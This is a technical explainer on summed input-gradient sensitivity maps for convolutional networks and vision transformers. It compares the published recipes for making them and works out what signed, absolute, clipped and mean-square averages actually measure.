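# Summed input gradients as sensitivity maps for vision models, and their limits

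## Input gradients and the two kinds of vision model

A sensitivity map of a vision model is an array the size of an image. The number at each pixel position measures how strongly the model's output responds, over many different pictures, to a small change there. The map shows whether the model responds more to some positions than to others, regardless of what is in the picture. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients to test what it describes as the usual expectation, that all pixels, or at least neighbouring ones, contribute about equally to the output. *One Pixel is All I Need* (Deng and Zhou, 2024) later made nearly the same kind of map, called a "perturbation sensitivity distribution map", for work on attacks against image classifiers, which are models that assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

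### From pixels to a loss

A digital picture is an array of numbers with a height, a width and a third axis, which *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) calls the channel axis. In a colour picture, this axis holds a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most programs rescale them, for instance to between 0 and 1, before the model receives them. Below, x stands for the whole list of numbers.

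The classifier uses x to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A model for ImageNet, the field's standard photograph benchmark, has 1,000 classes and so 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three classes, logits of 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 1 for cat give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

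Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the model is. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture shows a dog and 3.17 if it shows a cat.

### The input gradient

Choose one output of the model, say the dog logit, and call it f(x). The input gradient g is the list of numbers that tells how fast f changes as each entry of x changes, with all the other entries held still. It has as many entries as the image has values, 150,528 here, and it belongs to one particular image. For a small change d to the image,

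f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d

where g·d means: multiply each entry of g by the matching entry of d and add up the products. Mathematicians call this the first-order approximation.

Suppose a pixel's red value is 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its entry in g is 0.8. Raising the red value alone to 0.51 makes g·d equal to 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the dog logit should rise from 4 to about 4.008. If the pixel's green value, whose entry in g is −0.3, also rises by 0.01, the predicted logit is 4.005 instead. The slope depends on the units. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be 0.8/255, or about 0.003 per step. For a larger change in the red value, from 0.50 to 1.00, the formula predicts a logit of 4.4, but the slope may not stay at 0.8 over that range, so the true logit may be very different.

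Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start with a linear model, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Its gradient g is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so one gradient is enough to show which positions the model responds to. A deep network is far from linear. Its gradient changes from image to image, so g describes the network only near the image for which it was computed.

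The choice of f also matters. If brightening a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, the dog logit has a positive gradient there, but the probabilities and the loss don't change. The gradient of the loss equals the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the gradient of the true class's logit. When the model gives the true class a probability near 1, the loss gradient is therefore close to zero, even if the true class's logit has a large gradient. Simonyan and colleagues used logits because a probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall.

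### How one backward pass covers every pixel

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, finds g with one run forward and one backward. Changing one value at a time and measuring the change in the output would take 150,529 runs for 150,528 values, including one on the untouched image. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains backpropagation with the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes y and keeps every intermediate result. The backward pass works from y back to the inputs, computing how strongly y responds to a small change in each intermediate result. If a quantity affects y by several routes, the backward pass adds their contributions. For example, x₂ affects y through the product, which contributes 2, and through the sine, which contributes −cos 5 ≈ −0.28,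 for a total of 1.72. The same backward pass gives 5.5 for x₁.

Calculating a gradient backwards from the output takes fewer operations when a function has many inputs and few outputs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares the two directions by operation count, which grows with the number of inputs if the calculation starts from the input end and with the number of outputs if it starts from the output end. For a single logit, that means 150,528 inputs against one output. Baydin and colleagues report that computing the whole gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at four to five times. Even at five times, changing the input values one by one would take about 30,000 times as much computation. The backward method needs more memory, because the intermediate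 results have to stay available until the backward pass reaches them. In training, the calculation gives the gradient for the model's weights, which the training program then adjusts. For an input gradient, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues to the pixels.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers, most of them convolutions. A convolution slides a kernel, a small grid of weights, over its input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products to get one output value. The weights stay the same at every position. A layer has many kernels, and each produces its own output grid, or feature map. Between convolutions, the network usually applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

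The stride is the number of pixels that the kernel moves at each step; with a stride of 2 the output is about half as wide and half as high as the input. Zero padding puts a border of zeros around the input. Without it every layer trims the edges: in an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers with 5 by 5 kernels shrink an image of 240 by 240 pixels to 200 by 200 and cut away 30% of its area. Pooling also slides a window over its input, but it puts out the average or the maximum of the values in the window instead of a weighted sum. For an input of width i, a kernel of width k, stride s and p zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

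o = ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. Their first layer has 7 by 7 kernels and a stride of 2. With three zeros on each side, the formula gives feature maps that are ⌊(224 + 6 − 7)/2⌋ + 1 = 112 pixels wide and high. A 3 by 3 maximum pooling with stride 2 reduces them to 56 by 56, and further layers with stride 2 reduce them to 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7. The network then averages each of the last feature maps into one number, and a final layer turns these numbers into 1,000 logits.

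Simonyan and colleagues also work out what the backward pass does at each type of layer. A convolution layer convolves the gradient with the flipped kernel. A ReLU passes the gradient where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window. The kernel weights and strides are the same for every picture, but the picture determines which ReLUs pass the gradient and which value is largest in each pooling window. This is a good part of why two pictures give different gradients in the same network.

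### Vision transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, building it around an operation called self-attention. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images with as few changes as possible. Self-attention compares every item of its input with every other, so treating each pixel of a 224 by 224 image as an item would require about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer. The vision transformer therefore first cuts the image into square patches. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels give a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

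A linear layer, the patch embedding, then turns each patch into a vector by multiplying its 768 numbers by a matrix of learned weights. All 196 patches use the same matrix, so pixels at the same position in different patches have the same weights. This layer is equivalent to a convolution with a 16 by 16 kernel and a stride of 16. Its windows lie side by side, whereas the 7 by 7 windows of a ResNet's first layer overlap, so the two layers produce different grids in the sensitivity maps.

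Self-attention alone does not account for the order of the patches. If they were shuffled, the result for each patch would be the same. The model therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs by position, to each patch vector. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours in the image, so the model has to learn this from the data. The model also processes one extra vector, the class token, alongside the 196 patch vectors. Its final value serves as a summary of the image, from which the last layer computes the logits.

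A self-attention layer multiplies each vector by learned matrices to produce three others, a query, a key and a value. To update one patch, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every patch, divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax to get weights that add up to one. The new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. If there were only three patches, with scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and then a small network processes each vector separately. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 such layers.

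In a vision transformer, a change in one corner of the image can affect the vector for the opposite corner in the first layer. In a convolutional network, the effect has to spread through many layers to get that far, because each kernel covers only a small neighbourhood. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used 5,000 images to measure how far attention heads reach, and found both short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers of vision transformers.

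The Swin Transformer (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lies somewhere in between. It cuts the image into patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 56 by 56 patches of 48 numbers each, and restricts self-attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. In every second layer the windows shift by three patches, so that information can cross their borders. Deeper in the network, it merges neighbouring patches in groups of 2 by 2, which shrinks the grid from 56 patches per side to 28, 14 and 7, the same sizes as in a ResNet.

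### A map of one image and a map of many

For either kind of model, a picture of the input gradient for a single image is a saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the top-scoring class's logit and keep, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, sum the three absolute values instead.

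The bright parts of a saliency map mostly lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues relied on this to locate objects with a network trained on labels alone, without object positions. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, used a colour-based program to extend both to the rest of the image, and drew a box around the result. With five guesses for each image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. That is respectable for a by-product of classification, but well behind the winner, which was trained with object positions and failed on 29.9%. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) say that raw gradients match meaningful regions roughly at best, with many bright pixels that look randomly scattered. To reduce this noise, they average the maps of several dozen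 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. They call the results sensitivity maps too, so the term can mean two things in the literature, but each averaged map still describes a single photograph.

Kim and colleagues note that the gradient of one image is sparse and depends on that image, and that the network's own characteristics emerge only when gradients are averaged over many images. In the saliency map of a dog, the value at row 100, column 60 may be high because an ear is there. In other pictures, the same spot may hold grass or a car door. An average that is still high there after a thousand unrelated pictures can't be explained by what any one of them shows.

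## How a sensitivity map is made

Making a sensitivity map requires a trained model, a set of inputs and a program that computes input gradients. The general procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose N inputs, either pictures or arrays of random noise, and prepare them the way the model expects, with the right size and normalisation.
2. Choose the output f to differentiate, for example the logit of the top-scoring class.
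3. For each input, run the model forward and backward once to get the input gradient.
4. Combine the red, green and blue entries of each pixel into one number.
5. Decide what to do with the signs: keep them, take absolute values or squares, or replace negative numbers with zero. Some recipes do this before step 4.
6. Add up the N arrays position by position, and divide by N if the map should be an average.
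7. Rescale the result so that a screen can show it as a picture.

Layers that work differently during training must be in evaluation mode. During training, for instance, batch normalisation rescales internal values using statistics from the whole batch, so one image's gradient would depend on the other images in the batch. Kim and colleagues recommend running the images one at a time, because the program has to process the signs of each image's gradient before summing the gradients. Larger batches also work if the images don't affect each other and the program keeps their gradients separate up to step 6.

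### The published recipes

Kim and colleagues started from the effective receptive field, the region of the image that measurably affects one chosen internal feature, a concept they credit to a 2016 paper by Luo and colleagues. They then applied the same calculation to the model's final output and called this the dead pixel test, because it looks for positions that have little effect on the output in any picture. For each image they average the gradient over the three colour channels and set negative values to zero. Then they average over the dataset:

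R(i, j) = average over images of max(0, (g_red + g_green + g_blue)/3)

Here g_red, g_green and g_blue are the three gradient entries of the pixel at row i and column j. The paper, published in *Pattern Recognition Letters* in 2023, differentiates "the logit before softmax layer" but does not specify which class the logit belongs to. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to vision transformers, but differentiated the internal features of the central patch instead of a class score.

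Deng and Zhou's recipe is much shorter. They compute the gradient for each of 1,000 images, which are either random images or random noise, and sum the gradients. They do not say in the paper which output they differentiate, how they combine the colour channels or what they do with the signs. They cite SmoothGrad but not the 2021 study, so they probably rediscovered the method independently, calling the result a "perturbation sensitivity distribution map".

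An older formula leaves less open. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, studied models that estimate how likely an image is under each class and choose the class with the highest value. They wanted to know how large an area of the image the features at the centre of the last feature maps respond to. There are 3,072 such features, u₁ to u₃₀₇₂, and the sensitivity at a pixel is

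S(i, j) = average over images of Σₖ Σₗ |∂uₗ/∂xᵢⱼₖ|

where k runs over the three colour channels, l runs over the features, and ∂uₗ/∂xᵢⱼₖ is the input gradient of feature uₗ. With a single logit in place of the features, this is an absolute map of the classifier's output.

| Choice | Deng and Zhou | Kim and colleagues | Mackowiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 images or 1,000 noise images | a "sufficiently large" set of photographs | test images |
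| Output | not stated | a logit, class not stated | 3,072 central features |
| Colour channels | not stated | average of the three | sum of absolute values |
| Signs | not stated | negatives set to zero after averaging the channels | absolute value of every entry |
| Combination | sum | average | average |

Mackowiak and colleagues add that other definitions, such as squared gradients, would be equally sensible and always showed the same behaviour. But they were concerned with the width of a broad bright area, so the choice could still matter for a fine grid, where neighbouring pixels differ.

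Neither Deng and Zhou nor Kim and colleagues link to code for their maps, so anyone repeating Deng and Zhou's work has to guess three of the seven steps. Mackowiak and colleagues released code and a trained model. No replication of the 2021 or the 2024 map seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

The closest recent evidence comes from research on single images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with 16 by 16 patches, all with the same training and preprocessing. Its maps show how the pixels of a training image influence the result for a test image, and the vision transformer's maps consistently had a visible patch structure. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) report grid-like patterns in vision transformers that are "stable across inputs". They found these patterns in the part of the input gradient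 that remains when the attention weights and other input-dependent factors inside the model are held constant. They suppress the grid because they think it explains little about any one image, and do so by averaging over slightly shifted or rotated copies of the image.

Both findings are consistent with the patch pattern that Deng and Zhou reported, but neither study sums gradients over a large set of unrelated images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also describes the pattern somewhat differently, with values that often look uniform within a patch, whereas Deng and Zhou found higher values at the centre than at the edges.

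### Choosing the inputs

Averaging removes only what differs between the images. For their pretrained networks, Kim and colleagues used the test images of CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. If most of the birds are near the middle of the picture, the network's response to birds there stays in the average, even with many photographs. This matters a good deal for broad differences between the middle of the map and its border, but hardly at all for a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, because birds don't line up with alternate columns of pixels.

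Random noise avoids this problem because it contains no birds or other objects and its centre is no different from its edges. But it is also unlike anything in the training data of a classifier trained on photographs. The classifier's ReLUs may switch on in combinations that no photograph produces, and it may assign nearly all the noise images to the same few classes. In that case, a thousand noise images would cover much less of the model's behaviour than one would expect from so many. Deng and Zhou write that meaningful images, or images from the training set, work better, but they don't measure how much better. It is sensible to use noise to make a second map. If a grid appears with both photographs and noise, the content of the photographs can't be its cause.

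The number of images also varies. *PeLK* (2024), which introduces a convolutional network with very large kernels, uses 50 validation images, resized to 1024 by 1024 pixels, for a related map of how much each pixel contributes to the centre of the last feature map. The random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. If the absolute gradient at a position has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, the error is about 14% of the mean with 50 images and about 3% with 1,000. A broad bright area is still visible with a 14% error, but a 10% difference between two neighbouring pixels may not be. A simple check is to make a separate map from each half of the images, since a pattern that appears in only one map is noise.

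For a vision transformer with 16 by 16 pixel patches, one can also average the map over its 196 patches to get a 16 by 16 summary, with one value for each pixel position within a patch. If the errors in different patches are independent, this shrinks them by another factor of 14. Averaging removes any differences between patches, so the summary is only useful for studying the pattern within them.

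### Choosing the output

The loss is a tempting choice, since every training program already computes it. But it gives the images very unequal weights. With only two classes, let p be the probability that the model assigns to the true one. The loss gradient is then

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × (gradient of the true logit − gradient of the other logit)

An image with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.50 gets a weight of 0.50. Suppose 1,000 images have logit gradients of about equal size, with 900 images at p = 0.99 and 100 at p = 0.50. The 900 confident images contribute 900 × 0.01 = 9 units to an absolute map, and the 100 uncertain ones contribute 100 × 0.50 = 50, so a tenth of the images supplies about 85% of the map. The imbalance should be worst for training images, which are among the inputs Deng and Zhou recommend, because the model tends to be most confident on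 them. Computing a loss also requires a true label, which a noise image doesn't have.

The gradient of the true class's probability has a different weight, p(1 − p). Like the loss gradient's weight, it is small when the model gives the true class a high probability, but it is also small when the model gets the image badly wrong. At p = 0.01, the loss gradient has a weight of 0.99 and the probability gradient has a weight of about 0.01.

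A logit gradient contains no such factor, so an image that the model classifies confidently counts as much as any other image with an equally large gradient. A logit map is therefore better for describing how the model responds to images in general. A loss map is better for showing where small changes would most affect the training objective, and the extra weight on difficult images is appropriate there because changes to those images affect the objective more.

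The map also depends on which logit is used. If f is the dog logit for every image, the result is a sensitivity map for the dog class, whatever the images show. Gu and colleagues differentiate the output for each image's predicted class. Averaging these gradients over many classes gives a map of the model as a whole.

Another weakness of logits is that two models with identical probabilities for every image can have different logit maps, because adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Rescaling the maps can't fix this, but differentiating a difference between logits can. For example, in the top logit minus the mean of all the logits, the added quantity cancels, and differentiating this takes no extra backward pass.

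### Colour channels and signs

Suppose a pixel has gradient entries of 0.6 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.2 for blue. The average is 0.1, the sum of the absolute values is 1.3 and the largest absolute value is 0.6. All three are legitimate, but they measure different things. Three times the average is the slope when all three channels brighten equally, as when a grey pixel becomes a lighter grey. It is small here because the red and green effects nearly cancel. The sum of absolute values is the largest slope possible when every channel changes by the same amount but each can go up or down, which here means more red, less green and more blue. A network that responds strongly to colour but weakly to brightness would look insensitive in a map made from channel averages.

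If all the signs are reversed, to −0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, the average becomes −0.1, and the method of Kim and colleagues records a zero. They say they drop negative values because these would cancel positive ones from other images, and because they aim to accumulate contributions to the output. But a negative slope only means that darkening the pixel, rather than brightening it, raises the logit. The model is just as sensitive to the pixel, and an absolute or squared average keeps that sensitivity but loses its direction.

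The order of the steps also affects the amount of computation. In the effective receptive field calculation, Kim and colleagues average the central features into one number and then differentiate it, which takes one backward pass per image. Mackowiak and colleagues take the absolute value of each feature's gradient separately. With ordinary backpropagation, this takes 3,072 backward passes per image, but it prevents two features that respond in opposite ways to the same pixel from cancelling. A single logit takes only one backward pass, and there are no other outputs for its gradient to cancel with.

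### Why the raw values depend on the setup

Each value in the map is a change in the output divided by a change in a pixel, and the scales of both the output and the pixel are partly arbitrary.

Doubling all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer doubles every logit. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, wolf and cat become 8, 4 and 2. The highest-scoring class stays the same for every image, so the original and rescaled models make the same predictions and have the same accuracy. But every logit gradient also doubles, which doubles every value in a signed or absolute map and quadruples every value in a mean-square map. This doesn't mean that the rescaled model is twice as easy to disturb, because its logits are also twice as far apart.

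Doubling the logits changes the loss map less uniformly. The probability for dog rises from 0.84 to 0.98. If the picture shows a dog, the weight 1 − p falls from 0.16 to 0.02, so the loss gradient shrinks to about a quarter of its size even though the logit slopes have doubled. If the picture shows a cat, the model is wrong and the weight was already close to 1, so the loss gradient roughly doubles. Because the first image now contributes less to the loss map and the second contributes more, the map may change in shape as well as scale.

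On the pixel side, most models receive normalised values: the program subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another, σ. The usual ImageNet values of σ are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1, while some vision transformers use 0.5 for all three. By the chain rule,

gradient for the normalised value = σ × gradient for the original pixel value

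It is often most convenient to compute the gradient at the normalised input, but its size then depends on the σ used for normalisation. If two models' outputs rise by the same amount when a pixel gets brighter, the model with σ = 0.5 has gradient values about 2.2 times as large as the one with σ ≈ 0.225. Dividing each channel's gradient by that channel's σ before combining the channels removes the difference. For ImageNet, the three σ values are so close that this division hardly changes the shape of the map.

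Resizing has larger effects. Deng and Zhou made a map of a Swin Transformer from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. The model takes 224 by 224 pixels, so each image has to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. The simplest method turns each original pixel into a block of 7 × 7 = 49 identical pixels. A change to the original pixel changes all 49, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If each has a gradient of 0.01, the original pixel has a gradient of 0.49. Smoother methods spread the weights over a wider neighbourhood, but away from the border the weights still add up to 49. Shrinking an image reduces the gradients instead. If a program averages 2 by 2 blocks to shrink a photograph from 448 to 224 pixels per side, each original pixel has a quarter of the gradient of the pixel it goes into.

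A map in the coordinates of the small picture would also lose the detail that matters most here. Summing over 7 by 7 blocks largely removes a pattern that repeats every two pixels, and a 16-pixel patch covers only about 2.3 pixels of the original picture. The map should therefore have the same resolution as the model's input. Deng and Zhou's map evidently does, since they report its highest value at coordinates 108 and 209, which lie outside a 32 by 32 picture. Enlargement also makes the input itself unusual for a model trained on real photographs at 224 pixels, because a blurry or blocky picture has none of their fine texture, though it is less unusual than noise.

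The average signed slope per pixel also depends on the model's input size. A model that takes 384 by 384 pixels has 2.9 times as many input pixels as one that takes 224 by 224. If brightening the whole picture by a given amount has the same effect on both models' outputs, the average slope must be 2.9 times smaller for the model with the larger input.

### Comparing the maps of two models

Dividing each absolute map by its average over all positions cancels the constant factors. A value of 1.3 then means 30% above the map's average, whatever the scale of the logits. A mean-square map needs a square root before this division. The average of a signed map can be close to zero, so a signed map needs a different divisor, such as the mean of its absolute values.

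Kim and colleagues measure the unevenness of a map with two indices. The first is the average absolute difference between neighbouring pixels, and the second does the same for the curvature. They state no normalisation for either. Suppose a row of the map reads 1, 3, 1, 3, so that the average difference is 2. If all logits are doubled, the row reads 2, 6, 2, 6 and the difference is 4, although the pattern is no stronger relative to the map. Dividing the difference by the mean of the row gives 1 in both cases. When they compare the indices before and after a change to a network's kernels, a drop could therefore in principle come partly from a lower overall level. This objection does not apply to their pictures of the maps, in which the checkerboard pattern disappears after the change.

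Some quantities can be compared without dividing the maps, because a constant factor does not change them. These include the order of positions from most to least sensitive, the ratio between the centres and edges of patches, and the share of the total that falls in the outer part of the image. The location of the highest value is also unaffected, and Deng and Zhou use only this location from their Swin map to place their trigger. Mackowiak and colleagues compare the widths of their maps at half the maximum height, which do not depend on scale either.

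Another option is to divide each image's gradient by its total size before adding the gradients together. Every image then has the same weight, and with two classes the factor 1 − p cancels from the loss gradient. The drawback is that an image the model hardly responds to counts as much as one it responds to strongly.

To compare the overall sensitivity of two models, their slopes have to be related to the decision. For each image, the difference between the two highest logits can be divided by the absolute value of that difference's slope at a pixel. To a first-order approximation, the result is how much that pixel would have to change for the two classes to tie. With logits of 4 and 2 and a slope of 0.8, the result is 2.5. This is more than the whole range from black to white, so the approximation predicts that changing this pixel alone cannot alter the label. Doubling all the logits also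 doubles the slope and leaves the result at 2.5. This makes the results comparable between models in a way that raw slopes are not, although the approximation may be far off for changes this large.

These comparisons are fair only if both maps use the same input images, the same definition of the output, and the same treatment of channels and signs. It also helps to compare the numbers as well as the pictures, because many plotting programs set a map's lowest value to black and its highest to white. A map whose values run from 0.99 to 1.01 then looks as uneven as one whose values run from 0.5 to 1.5. Dividing each map by its average and plotting both on the same brightness scale avoids this. Resizing a map for a screen or printer can also erase a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel or turn it into false stripes, and Kim and colleagues urge readers of their 2023 study to view the maps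 on a screen and zoom in.

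## What the different averages measure

Two sensitivity maps made from the same gradients can rank two pixels in opposite order if one map keeps the gradients' signs and the other drops them. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Deng and Zhou derive what their averages measure. The derivations below cover a single pixel value and use only the first-order approximation. Let gₙ be the gradient entry for that value in image n. Changing the value by a small amount h then changes the model's output for that image by about gₙh.

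### What each average predicts

Suppose someone adds the same h to this pixel value in every image. The average change in the output is

average of gₙh = h × mean(g)

The signed map therefore gives the average effect of making the same change to every image, with increases for some images offsetting decreases for others. A universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, is one such change.

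Now suppose the person can either brighten or darken the pixel by h in each image, and picks whichever direction raises the output. The output rises by h|gₙ| in image n and by h × mean|g| on average, which is what the absolute map shows. This number is also the average size of the output's movement, up or down, under the fixed change.

For the mean-square map, let the change be random noise with mean zero and variance σ², drawn separately for each image. The expected change in the output is zero, but the expected squared change in image n is σ²gₙ². Averaged over the images, this gives

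expected squared change = σ² × mean(g²)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the mean square is 9, the expected squared change is 0.0001 × 9 = 0.0009, so the output typically moves by about 0.03.

The noise formula extends to all pixels at once. Squaring the total change produces cross terms, each containing the noise from two different pixels or colour channels, and these average to zero if the noise is independent across pixels and channels. The expected squared change is then σ² times the sum of the mean-square map. Each value in the map is one pixel's contribution to that sum, added over its colour channels. The earlier example pixel, with gradient entries of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2, contributes 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.65.

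That leaves clipping, the method of Kim and colleagues. For any number g, max(0, g) = (|g| + g)/2, since the right-hand side is g when g is positive and zero when g is negative. Averaging both sides gives

mean of max(0, g) = (mean|g| + mean(g))/2

The clipped map is thus exactly halfway between the absolute map and the signed map. (In their case, g is the average of the three channel gradients.) Multiplied by h, the clipped map gives the average rise in the output if someone brightens the pixel in the images where that raises the output and leaves the other images unchanged.

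### Three pixels in four images

The differences are easiest to see with very few images.

| Pixel | Gradients in the four images | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Clipped sum | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| B | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the signed map, the output appears insensitive to pixel A but sensitive to pixel B. A's value is three times B's in the absolute map and nine times B's in the mean-square map. All of these values are correct. Brightening A by 0.1 in all four images changes the output by +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3. These changes average to zero, even though each is three times as large as the change from brightening B by the same amount. In a photograph classifier, for example, brightening a pixel on the coat might raise the dog logit for a white dog and lower it for a black one.

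Taking the absolute value after adding up the gradients doesn't help, because the sum for A is already zero.

The clipped map is zero at pixel C, although C affects the output as much as B does. A second clipped map, made from −g, would recover C, and the two clipped maps add up to the absolute map. If positive and negative gradients roughly balance at every position, the signed mean is close to zero and the clipped map is about half the absolute map, with the same pattern. To check this for a given network, a program that already has the gradients only needs to keep two running sums instead of one.

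### The linear model of 2021

Kim and colleagues also use their map to predict how far a changed pixel moves the logit. A network built from ReLUs and similar functions is piecewise linear, so near any one image the logit equals a constant plus the sum, over all pixels and channels, of each pixel value times its gradient. The gradients and the constant differ from image to image, so to get one model for all images, Kim and colleagues replace each gradient with the clipped average R(i, j) and the constant with its average. They describe the result as "obtained from the mean over images". In this model, changing one colour value at row i and column j by ε changes the logit by εR(i, j).

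But R exceeds the mean gradient by the average of max(0, −g) over all images, because max(0, g) − g = max(0, −g). The two are equal only where no image has a negative gradient. For pixel A, the model predicts that the logit rises by 1.5ε in every image, but the actual changes are +3ε and −3ε. For pixel C, it predicts no change, but the logit falls by ε in every image. Because R is never negative, the model also implies that brightening a pixel can't lower the logit of any class.

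The channel average adds another error. If the colour pixel above had the same three gradients in every image, the model would predict a change of 0.1ε for its red value, but the true change is 0.6ε.

Using the signed mean instead of R would remove the bias, because the mean is the fixed slope with the smallest average squared error. But the model would still be inaccurate for pixel A, where the best fixed slope is zero, which is wrong by 3 in every image.

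Kim and colleagues don't need a linear model to show that the same ε matters more at some positions than at others. The average size of the change is ε × mean|g|, which can be computed directly from an absolute map. Where the signs balance, R is half of mean|g| and ranks the positions correctly. So the flaw undermines the predicted direction and amount of the change, but it is no reason to doubt the checkerboard pattern in their map.

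### The same problem in sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis studies which inputs drive the output of a computer model, such as a climate or engineering simulation. Researchers in this field encountered cancellation long before anyone made maps of image classifiers. In 1991, Morris proposed a way to find the few important inputs among many that takes little computation. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) describes the method as moving one input by a step Δ and dividing the change in the output by Δ. Morris called the result an elementary effect. Repeating this from several starting points gives each input a distribution of elementary effects, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.

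The mean μ corresponds to the signed map and has the same weakness. An important input can have a low μ if its effects have both signs, so users had to look at μ and σ together. Campolongo and colleagues found this inconvenient for models with many inputs and outputs, and proposed μ*, the mean of the absolute elementary effects, which they consider enough on its own to rank inputs reliably.

μ* drops the sign of the effect, but comparing it with μ recovers the sign, and computing μ takes no extra model runs. If both are high, the effect always goes in the same direction, and if μ is low while μ* is high, the direction varies. For a sensitivity map, the equivalent comparison is the ratio |mean(g)|/mean|g|, which is 0 for pixel A and 1 for pixels B and C.

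A worked case appears in Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, which introduces a software package for this kind of analysis. They trained a small network on data generated by

Y = X₁² − 0.5X₂ + a little noise

where the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also gave the network a third input, X₃, that has no connection with Y. The slope for X₁ is 2X₁, which is negative as often as it is positive. The network's average slope for X₁ was accordingly about 0, with a standard deviation of about 2. For X₂, the slope was close to −0.5 throughout, and for X₃ it was close to zero.

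A signed average would therefore rank X₁ level with the irrelevant X₃, although X₁ accounts for nearly 90% of the variance of Y. Clipping negative gradients to zero would give X₁ an average of about 0.8, but X₂ would fall to about zero because its slope is negative. The absolute average gives about 1.6 for X₁, 0.5 for X₂ and nearly 0 for X₃, which is the right order.

One important difference between Morris's method and a gradient map is the step size. When each input can take four levels, the usual choice of Δ is two thirds of the input's range, which for a pixel is a change of 170 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, regard the very small steps of a derivative as an advantage, because a large step misses anything that varies over shorter distances. Small steps may be a disadvantage for someone who intends to change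 pixels by large amounts.

Gradients also take far less computation than Morris's method, which needs r(k + 1) model runs for k inputs and r starting points. For a full-sized image and ten starting points, that is about 1.5 million runs.

### Absolute values or squares

The absolute and mean-square maps both avoid cancellation, but they can disagree. Suppose pixel D has gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 6 in four images, and pixel E has a gradient of 2 in all four. The absolute map ranks E higher, with an average of 2 against 1.5. The mean-square map ranks D higher, with 9 against 4, because squaring gives more weight to the one image in which D matters a great deal.

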